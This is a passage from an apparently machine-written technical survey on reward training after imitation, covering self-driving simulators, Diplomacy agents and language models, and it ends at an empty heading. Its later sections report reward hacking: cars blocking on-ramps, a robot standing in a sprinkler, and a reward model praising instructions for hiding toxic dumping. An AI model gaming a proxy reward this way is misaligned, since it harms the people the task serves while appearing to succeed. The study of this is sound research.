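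Lu and colleagues judged how human-like the agents' driving was by comparing their steering and acceleration with the human recordings. The agent trained on reward alone used extreme settings much more often, which made it swerve and accelerate abruptly. Adding the cloning loss brought its actions close to the human pattern. They show this in graphs and don't summarize it as a single number.

The distance column is a second sign that the car drives differently from people. The reward gives no points for progress, so it does not penalise driving slowly on an empty road. In heavy traffic, slowing down can prevent a collision, and then the reward conflicts with people's wish to get somewhere. The average distances include both situations. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car travelled considerably farther with little loss of safety, which suggests that much of the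 slowness had done little to improve safety.

Lu and colleagues also categorized 40 of the combined agent's failures and 40 of MGAIL's. Seven of the combined agent's failures were collisions after it strayed into another lane or merged badly, while none of MGAIL's were. They attribute some failures to the lack of any reward for obeying traffic rules. This fits reward silence, but the sample is small, and a car may also have changed lanes to avoid something closer.

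Comparing the last two rows shows what human data adds to a reward. But none of these results shows what happens when a finished clone trains on the reward alone, because the cloning loss was applied throughout training.

### Rewarding only arrival

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, gave their agents even less guidance. A simulated car earned 1 point for reaching its destination within eight seconds and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. All the cars in a scene were copies of one agent. It learned from scratch, with or without a KL penalty for diverging from a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving.

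On the 200 training scenes, the average distance between the agent's path and the human's was 1.32 without the penalty and 0.54 with it. The share of cars that reached their destination fell by only about 1 percentage point. On 10,000 new scenes, the researchers tested the agents among copies and then among recordings of human drivers:

| | Reward alone | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reached destination, among copies | 85.7% | 86.7% |
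| Collided, among copies | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Reached destination, among recorded people | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Collided, among recorded people | 27.3% | 14.7% |

The two agents looked almost equally good when driving among copies of themselves. But the agent trained without the penalty collided nearly twice as often as the penalised one when driving among recorded human drivers, much as the account of conventions would predict. The clone had a collision rate similar to the penalised agent's, but reached its destination only 44 per cent of the time.

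The clone was also an imperfect guide. The researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions, and replaying those inferred actions sent more than 12 per cent of cars off the road. On the training scenes, only 2 to 4 per cent of the penalised agents left the road when driving among copies of themselves. The reward corrected many of the clone's errors without changing its general manner of driving.

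Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, with about 140 times as much simulated experience. The agent still gained 1 point for arriving, but now lost 1 point for a collision or for leaving the road. When trained without human data, it collided in 2.7 per cent of drives among recorded people. The simulator, the reward and the choice of test car had also changed, but the size of the improvement suggests that much of the earlier agent's trouble came from too little training.

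A difference remained after this much longer training. The researchers measured realism with a score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that compares the behaviour of simulated vehicles with recordings.

| | Reward alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Collisions caused by the agent | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
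| Drives completed without incident | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average length of a drive, in steps | 38 | 64 |

The share of successful drives hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see no benefit from the human data. The agent with human data caused a third as many collisions but left the road more often. In a related comparison, an agent with human data also had far fewer severe crashes. Only 2 per cent of the crashes it caused involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about 23 per cent for the agent without human data.

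### Silence and conflict in one reward

Cornelisse and colleagues blame an underspecified reward for the strange conventions that self-play can produce. A car earns the same point for arriving whether it drove forwards, sideways or in reverse. This is an example of reward silence, at least when the manner of driving doesn't affect the time or the risk of a crash.

Speed is different. The reward never mentions it, but the researchers point out that agents maximise discounted return and therefore hurry. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. Arriving after 38 steps is then worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53:

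$$0.99^{38} \approx 0.68 \qquad 0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

If the slow car never crashes, and a crash by the fast car would come at about the time it would have arrived, the fast car has the higher expected return until its chance of crashing reaches about 11 per cent. Although the reward does not directly include speed, discounting makes it favour faster driving, which conflicts with the preferences of people who want a calmer drive. Discounting had the same effect on the reward in MetaDrive.

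The measurements fit this explanation. Without human data, the agent was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human's position along the road, but only 2.4 metres to one side. With human data, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The agent therefore differed from people mostly in how fast it drove. Some of the sideways difference came from swerving around other cars, possibly because the agent was going too fast, so the effects of speed and steering can't be fully separated here.

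Both self-play studies trained their agents from scratch, which limits what they can show about fine-tuning. The agents trained without a penalty had no human habits to lose. The results show that these rewards don't produce human-like driving by themselves, and it is a reasonable guess that they wouldn't preserve it either.

### Using realism as the reward

Developers of traffic simulators want simulated cars to behave like real ones, so they can use that resemblance as the reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) does this with a model called SMART-R1. The model learns from about 487,000 recorded scenes to predict the next short movement of every vehicle and pedestrian. The reward is the realism score from the Waymo competition.

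After ordinary cloning, Pei and colleagues train the model in three more stages. First, the model generates whole paths and learns by imitation to return to the recorded path when it drifts. They then train it on the reward, and finish with another round of imitation. They added this last round because earlier research found that reward training after imitation caused forgetting.

Each stage was tested on 2 per cent of the validation scenes. The path error in the table is the distance between the recording and the closest simulated future.

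| Training after cloning | Realism score | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.434 |
| Imitation | 0.7734 | 1.398 |
| Imitation twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 |
| Imitation, reward | 0.7740 | 1.422 |
| Imitation, reward, imitation | 0.7746 | 1.419 |

The full sequence has the highest realism score, but the table doesn't show much forgetting. Reward training raised realism but also increased the path error, which the final round of imitation barely reduced. A second round of imitation without any reward training increased the path error almost as much. The final round of imitation raised realism by only 0.0006, and Pei and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. Returning to imitation may have helped slightly, but the results don't show that it restored lost behaviour.

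In a comparison of training algorithms, three standard ones lowered an imitation-trained model's realism score from 0.7734 to 0.7701, 0.7682 and 0.7611. If all three used the realism score as their reward, as the set-up implies, the drops were a failure of optimisation rather than a conflict between reward and realism. Pei and colleagues blame a critic that was hard to train in one case and reliance on sampled behaviour in the other two. Their own algorithm encourages behaviour that scores above a fixed threshold of 0.77 and discourages the rest. Raising the threshold to 0.78 also left the score below its starting point.

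SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the competition's full test, which was first place at the time. In the paper's comparison, the best model with the same architecture trained only by imitation scored 0.7846. Collisions and departures from the road account for half the weight in this score, and speed, acceleration and turning for a fifth. Since recorded drivers rarely crash, a model can raise its score by crashing less without copying the finer details of how people drive.

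### When resemblance stands in for something else

Simulated drivers are meant to behave like people, and one that never made mistakes would be a poor test for a self-driving car. In Diplomacy, and for a car carrying passengers, behaving like a person is useful because it tends to bring cooperation or safety, but it doesn't always do so.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their agents with an imitation-trained version of SMART, the model that Pei and colleagues built on. This version was trained on 52 days of human driving and had a realism score of 0.755, higher than any self-play agent in the study. But it caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of drives, more than twice the rate of the agent with 30 minutes of human data.

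An agent may also need to understand human conventions more than follow them. When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, its penalty for departing from the clone is very weak after the opening turn, but it assumes that the other players may stay much closer to human habits. Cornelisse and colleagues found something similar when they trained agents among recorded drivers instead of copies of themselves. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of drives among recorded people, although they did worse than self-play agents when driving among their own copies. Training with the right partners can therefore provide some of the benefit of such a penalty.

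The most direct way to test whether an agent is a good partner is to ask people. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert Diplomacy players to judge the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent. The driving studies include no similar test with passengers or other drivers, and the recorded people in their simulators never react to what the agent does.

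## Does the same happen in language models?

Developers usually train language models in the same order, first to imitate answers that people wrote and then on a reward. The second stage can damage these models too, but in some experiments it did less harm than further imitation training, or repaired harm that imitation training had done.

### The two stages in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives each possible token a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the network prompts with answers, often written by people, and raise the probability of each token in those answers. The loss is the behavioural cloning loss, with tokens in place of steering movements. Pre-training had already made the network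 an imitator by training it to predict the next token in a vast amount of text.

The reward in the second stage can come from a reward model or an automatic check. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons of answers, in the way Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of video clips. An automatic check might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run tests on a program. The check is closer to a native reward because it comes with the task and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A reward model is meant to cover everything people care about but tends to get some of it wrong, while a check can be almost always right about correctness but leave out everything else.

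### Pushing a learned reward too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained too much on a learned reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model that had already learned from human-written answers to raise a small reward model's score, using the on-policy algorithm PPO without a KL penalty.

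The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone when $d$ reaches 12.2, and further training makes the model worse than the clone.

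Random error in the reward model can't explain this fall by itself. Suppose the model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point on the model's score then raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the gold score rises more slowly but never drops.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the change in what the policy writes. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. This is reward conflict, but it appears only as training moves the policy away from the answers on which the reward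 model was trained.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. The gold model was a substitute for people, so the experiments leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

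The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How much improvement can comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain $\Delta$ over the original policy satisfies

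$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even someone who knew exactly which of these was best would gain little from a longer list, because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

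Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, for instance, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, so they didn't test whether reinforcement learning reaches the same limit.

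A reward model can also fail to cover skills that the language model already had. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on human-written answers and then on a learned reward. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse than the original GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by continuing to train on some of the pre-training text during the reward stage, and people liked the answers just as much. This is much like replaying old data to a game-playing agent, and it suggests that the model could have kept the lost skills while still giving answers people liked.

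### A capable model and a flawed reward

A flawed reward is a particular risk for a model that is already good at its task. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation. They fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on data covering 7 of 19 categories of harm. They then trained a reward model about a seventh of its size on 8 categories, only one of which was among those 7, so several categories were new to both models.

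One answer gave instructions for hiding the dumping of toxic chemicals, as the prompt requested. The reward model had not learned about environmental damage and gave the answer a high score of 3.91. Another prompt was about how to trick people into fighting in a war. The answer stressed the need for informed consent, but the reward model gave it a score of −3.69.

Liu and colleagues looked for such errors where the reward and the original policy $\pi$ strongly disagreed. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated a conflict score for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

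$$\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sampled answers. If an answer's reward is two standard deviations above average and its log-probability is one below, its conflict score is 3. A high score doesn't show which network is wrong, since the reward may be correcting a fault in the policy. The researchers therefore obtained new feedback on the prompts with the most conflict, retrained the reward model, and trained the policy with PPO. GPT-4o or a stronger reward model provided the feedback in place of people.

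The table shows average scores from separate gold models, using the best settings with feedback from GPT-4o. The helpfulness experiment had a similar design, with each network trained on a different part of the data.

| Reward used in training | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original flawed reward | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Retrained on random examples | −1.46 | 1.06 |
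| Retrained on high-conflict examples | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Correcting the reward helped in both tasks, and high-conflict examples were more useful than random ones. Raising the threshold for conflict generally improved the results even though it left fewer examples. However, random feedback also tended to work better when there was less of it, which better targeting can't explain. The comparison has no score for the model before reward training, so we can't tell whether the flawed reward made a capable model worse, only that it produced a worse model than the corrected reward did.

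Learned rewards can improve on a clone. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had learned to summarise text from examples. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 26.2 per cent of the time. Training directly on human comparisons of summaries raised this to 49.7 per cent. The researchers also used the same comparisons to train a reward model, then trained the summariser on its own summaries as ranked by that reward model. With this method, the figure was 56.1 per cent.

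Most of the improvement therefore came from the comparisons, and the reward model added about 6 points. This gain is surprising because a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons used to train it. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule for good summaries takes fewer examples to learn, and training on it narrows the search to policies that satisfy such a rule. The result is compatible with the decline Gao and colleagues measured, since their gold score rose before it fell.

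### Rewarding only correct answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. The model became much better at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Since there was no supervised stage, these problems show what this reward fails to preserve from pre-training, not how it damages a fine-tuned clone.

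For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with supervised examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this language reward slightly reduced accuracy. If the choice of language had no effect on the correctness reward, the model could in principle have become more readable without losing accuracy. The drop suggests a mild conflict between the two rewards, although adding a second objective can also make training less effective.

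Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, also trained a model without a supervised stage. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model, 400 steps of reinforcement learning and compared its scores, all out of 100:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74.5 | 6.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.9 | 15.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 59.0 |
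| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 7.7 | 12.3 |

Questions on GPQA, the science test, have four options, so guessing would score about 25. The model's score of 15 suggests that many of its answers were in a form the test didn't accept, rather than that it had lost its scientific knowledge. The same problem might explain part of the collapse in safety. Either way, the model improved slightly at mathematics and became much less useful outside it.

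Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could hardly converge without supervised training first. Their starting models followed the task instructions so poorly that almost every attempt got a low score, which made the updates unstable. In one run, the reward rose while the success rate stayed low. The supervised stage isn't always necessary, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without it, probably because its much larger model already solved enough problems for the reward to be informative.

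Rewarding correct answers may also make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B supervised training on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning on maths problems. Across six maths and reasoning tests, the average success rate per attempt rose from 37.8 to 43.2 per cent during reinforcement learning. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts rose only from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent.

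The second measure has less room to improve, though. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 81 per cent of the time, so greater reliability barely changes the result. The figures give little sign of new abilities, but they don't prove that the answers became less varied. Greater reliability helps someone who needs one correct solution, but may not help someone looking for several different approaches.

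### Why reward training can forget less than imitation

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and GRPO, an on-policy algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

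They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it to do maths, answer science questions or use software tools. They also trained a large robot policy to pick up a can. To check for forgetting, they tested the language models on general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing many of them. The difference was largest in maths.

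The explanation concerns which correct answers each method teaches. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 40 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and wrong answers 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning tries the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it keeps the balance between them, the model ends with 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Its KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$ is then

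$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Now suppose the supervised examples always use B. A model that copies them perfectly is also correct every time, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Training has moved it from its usual correct answer to one it rarely gave before, and this larger change is more likely to disturb other behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from a success-or-failure reward in this way leads to the always-successful policy closest to the original. One condition restricts which policies the model can represent, and real networks may not satisfy it. To test the idea more fully, they trained a small network to label even handwritten digits with any even digit and odd ones with any odd digit, then measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence on the digit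 task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

The strongest test used supervised examples chosen to keep the small network as close as possible to its starting point. A network trained on these examples forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the reward-trained network also forgot no more than the network it copied. So the reduced forgetting came from which answers the network learned, and any method that teaches answers close to those the network already gives could have the same effect.

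The researchers also checked whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its mistakes. The model still forgot little when they removed the penalty for wrong answers and trained it only on its own correct ones. A method that used wrong answers but took its examples from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers therefore appears to be what limits forgetting, although on-policy training didn't prevent it in NetHack.

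These results compare the best trade-offs from dozens of training runs with each method, so they show what careful tuning can achieve. A single run can go badly, as the collapse in Jin and colleagues' safety score shows.

### Restoring what supervised training removed

Jin and colleagues included a supervised stage in their main experiments and tracked the damage through both that stage and the reward training after it. In one task, a model combines the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The researchers then tested the model with the same rule and with a new one, where they count as 11, 12 and 13.

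Performance on the new rule peaked early in supervised training and then declined, although the model kept improving on the familiar rule. Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost performance but rarely raised it above the early peak. Whether it helped depended on when it started. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a Qwen model trained with GRPO after different amounts of supervised training.

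| Supervised checkpoint | Familiar rule, before → after | New rule, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 → 20.6 | 19.7 → 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 19.7 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 → 67.5 | 14.1 → 7.7 |

Reward training from checkpoint 800 brought the new-rule score back to its level at checkpoint 100. When reward training started from checkpoint 1,500, it improved accuracy on the familiar rule but nearly halved it on the new one. Each test had only 234 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the late checkpoints consistently lost accuracy on the new rule.

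The researchers attribute the recovery to how each method treats alternative solutions. Many sets of cards have several correct formulas. Supervised training raises the probability of the formula in the recording and lowers the probability of the others, including correct ones. With a correctness reward, any correct formula counts, so the model no longer has to match one particular solution.

They attribute the limits on recovery to the balance of successes and failures. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. With groups of four, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time fails on every answer in 81 per cent of groups, and those groups provide no information about which answers are better. At a 50 per cent success rate, only one group in eight has four identical results. A 95 per cent success rate provides as little information as 5 per cent. In their most detailed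 experiment, which used PPO and a different model, recovery occurred when the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of familiar problems before reward training.

### Old skills, rewarded skills and unrewarded qualities

An average can combine skills that recover with skills that don't, so the next table shows each test from Jin and colleagues' broader experiment separately. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on worked reasoning and then with a reward on maths problems. The first column shows the model's results before either stage.

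| Test | At the start | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Specialist knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| Truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

The average almost returned to its starting level, but instruction following stayed 9 points below where it started. The recovery came largely from truthfulness and from knowledge tests, where careful reasoning probably helps the model choose the right answer. Some of the gains may be smaller than they look, because the MMLU-Pro scores all match whole numbers out of 70. This suggests that the test had 70 questions and that the model answered only four more correctly after reward training.

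The instruction-following result agrees with *RL's Razor*. In both studies, reinforcement learning on correct answers left older skills largely intact. In the instruction-following experiment, it also repaired little of the damage from imitation. One would expect this from a reward that doesn't measure instruction following and a training method that changes the model relatively little.

Staying close to the original model doesn't protect qualities that tend to go with wrong answers, however. Suppose a model writes in one language 90 per cent of the time and is correct in 30 per cent of those attempts. In the other 10 per cent, it mixes languages and is correct 60 per cent of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers in their original proportions, the share with mixed languages becomes

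$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.18$$

Language mixing nearly doubles, even though the new policy is the closest to the original of all those that are always correct. The reward doesn't depend on language, but it favours whatever helps the model find correct answers. If developers prevented the original model from mixing languages, its accuracy would fall from 33 to 30 per cent, a small drop like the one DeepSeek reported. The tests in *RL's Razor* might not detect the increase in mixing, because a model can keep its knowledge and programming skills while its reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

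## How well does keeping the agent close to the human policy protect what it learned?

With a KL penalty, the agent departs from the reference policy only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. For a single decision, a short formula gives the resulting policy, from which we can see which human behaviour the penalty keeps.

### What the penalty keeps

Suppose the car makes one choice, action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

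$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the usual proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of $r(a)$, the objective becomes

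$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update. The reference policy is the starting belief about good behaviour, the reward is new evidence, and $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts.

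Suppose the human driver yields at a merge 90 per cent of the time and cuts in the other 10 per cent. The reward is 1.0 for yielding and 1.5 for cutting in, although people prefer yielding. The table shows how often the trained car cuts in, and how often it would do so if both actions had the same reward.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Cuts in, rewards 1.0 and 1.5 | Cuts in, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
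| 1 | 0.155 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| No penalty | 1 | any value |

Under reward silence, where the rewards are equal, even a weak penalty keeps the human split. Under reward conflict, the penalty only delays the loss, because the car cuts in more often each time the developer lowers $\beta$. Increasing the reward gap has the same effect, since only the ratio of the gap to $\beta$ matters.

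The formula preserves the relative probabilities of actions that earn equal reward, but not necessarily every behavior the reward leaves out. For example, a model can start mixing languages more often if that helps it find correct answers.

The agent keeps some probability of taking any action that the reference policy sometimes takes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this fact to prove that its model can't collapse onto a few responses. But that probability can be negligible. At $\beta = 0.01$, the car would yield about twice in $10^{21}$ merges.

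The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. The penalty above averages over the agent's actions, while kickstarting and cloning replay average over the reference policy's actions. This second version grows without limit as the agent stops doing something the reference policy does. We calculate that, with the second version, the car would still yield in 1.8 per cent of merges at $\beta = 0.01$. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both versions while training language models with the first. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the first version, but the second fell much more slowly, which suggests that the models were still dropping some of the original model's ways of reasoning.

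### How closely training follows the formula

A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is small, such a network tends to settle on a few reliable answers, because any gain in success then outweighs closeness to the original model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to narrow comes from maximising average reward. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

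In one test, the result depended heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026) trained a small language model with six penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.3 and compared them with replay, which here means training again on correct solutions the model found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (83 per cent, compared with 80). On a task called MathIR, the model solved only 21 per cent of problems with the same penalty, compared with 82 per cent with replay.

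The initial model already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so staying close to it kept the answers varied. The formula could explain the poor result on MathIR if the initial model rarely solved those problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a penalty of 0.3 lets training multiply the odds of success by at most $e^{1/0.3} \approx 28$. A model that starts with 10 per cent success can then reach 76 per cent, but one that starts with 0.1 per cent can reach only 2.7 per cent.

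### A reward that is accurate only near the reference policy

A penalty makes most sense if the reward is a good guide to ordinary behaviour and fails only for unusual behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call the training reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward, which captures what people want, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

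In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. People want short journeys, but the cars are trained on a proxy, average speed. In normal traffic, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But the cars learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the agent's improvement over the reference policy under each reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

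$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 2. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward improves by at least 1. If $\chi^2$ is 16 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.5, so the agent may have become worse. The proof assumes that the agent never does anything the reference policy would never do, and using the bound requires an estimate of $r$.

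The bound concerns the states an agent reaches, whereas an ordinary KL penalty compares action probabilities within each state. Small changes in actions can add up to a large change in the states that follow. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. One policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its action probabilities were similar to the reference policy's, but it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a bound like theirs in general.

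They also prefer $\chi^2$ to KL because it penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy does, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, while the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the full ratio of 100.

The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in each of four simulations. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.

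| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended far below its reference policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the agent did no better than the reference policy. With the penalty on states and actions, the agent improved on the reference policy in all four tasks. However, each result uses the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose it that way. The penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes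 choosing a strength less of a problem.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in the special case of language models that write a single answer to a prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition by training agents to perform well under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In every task tested, its agents had a higher worst-case reward than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But its agents were trained for the worst case, so this doesn't show that they would also do better under the reward people have in mind.

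### Rare but enormous errors

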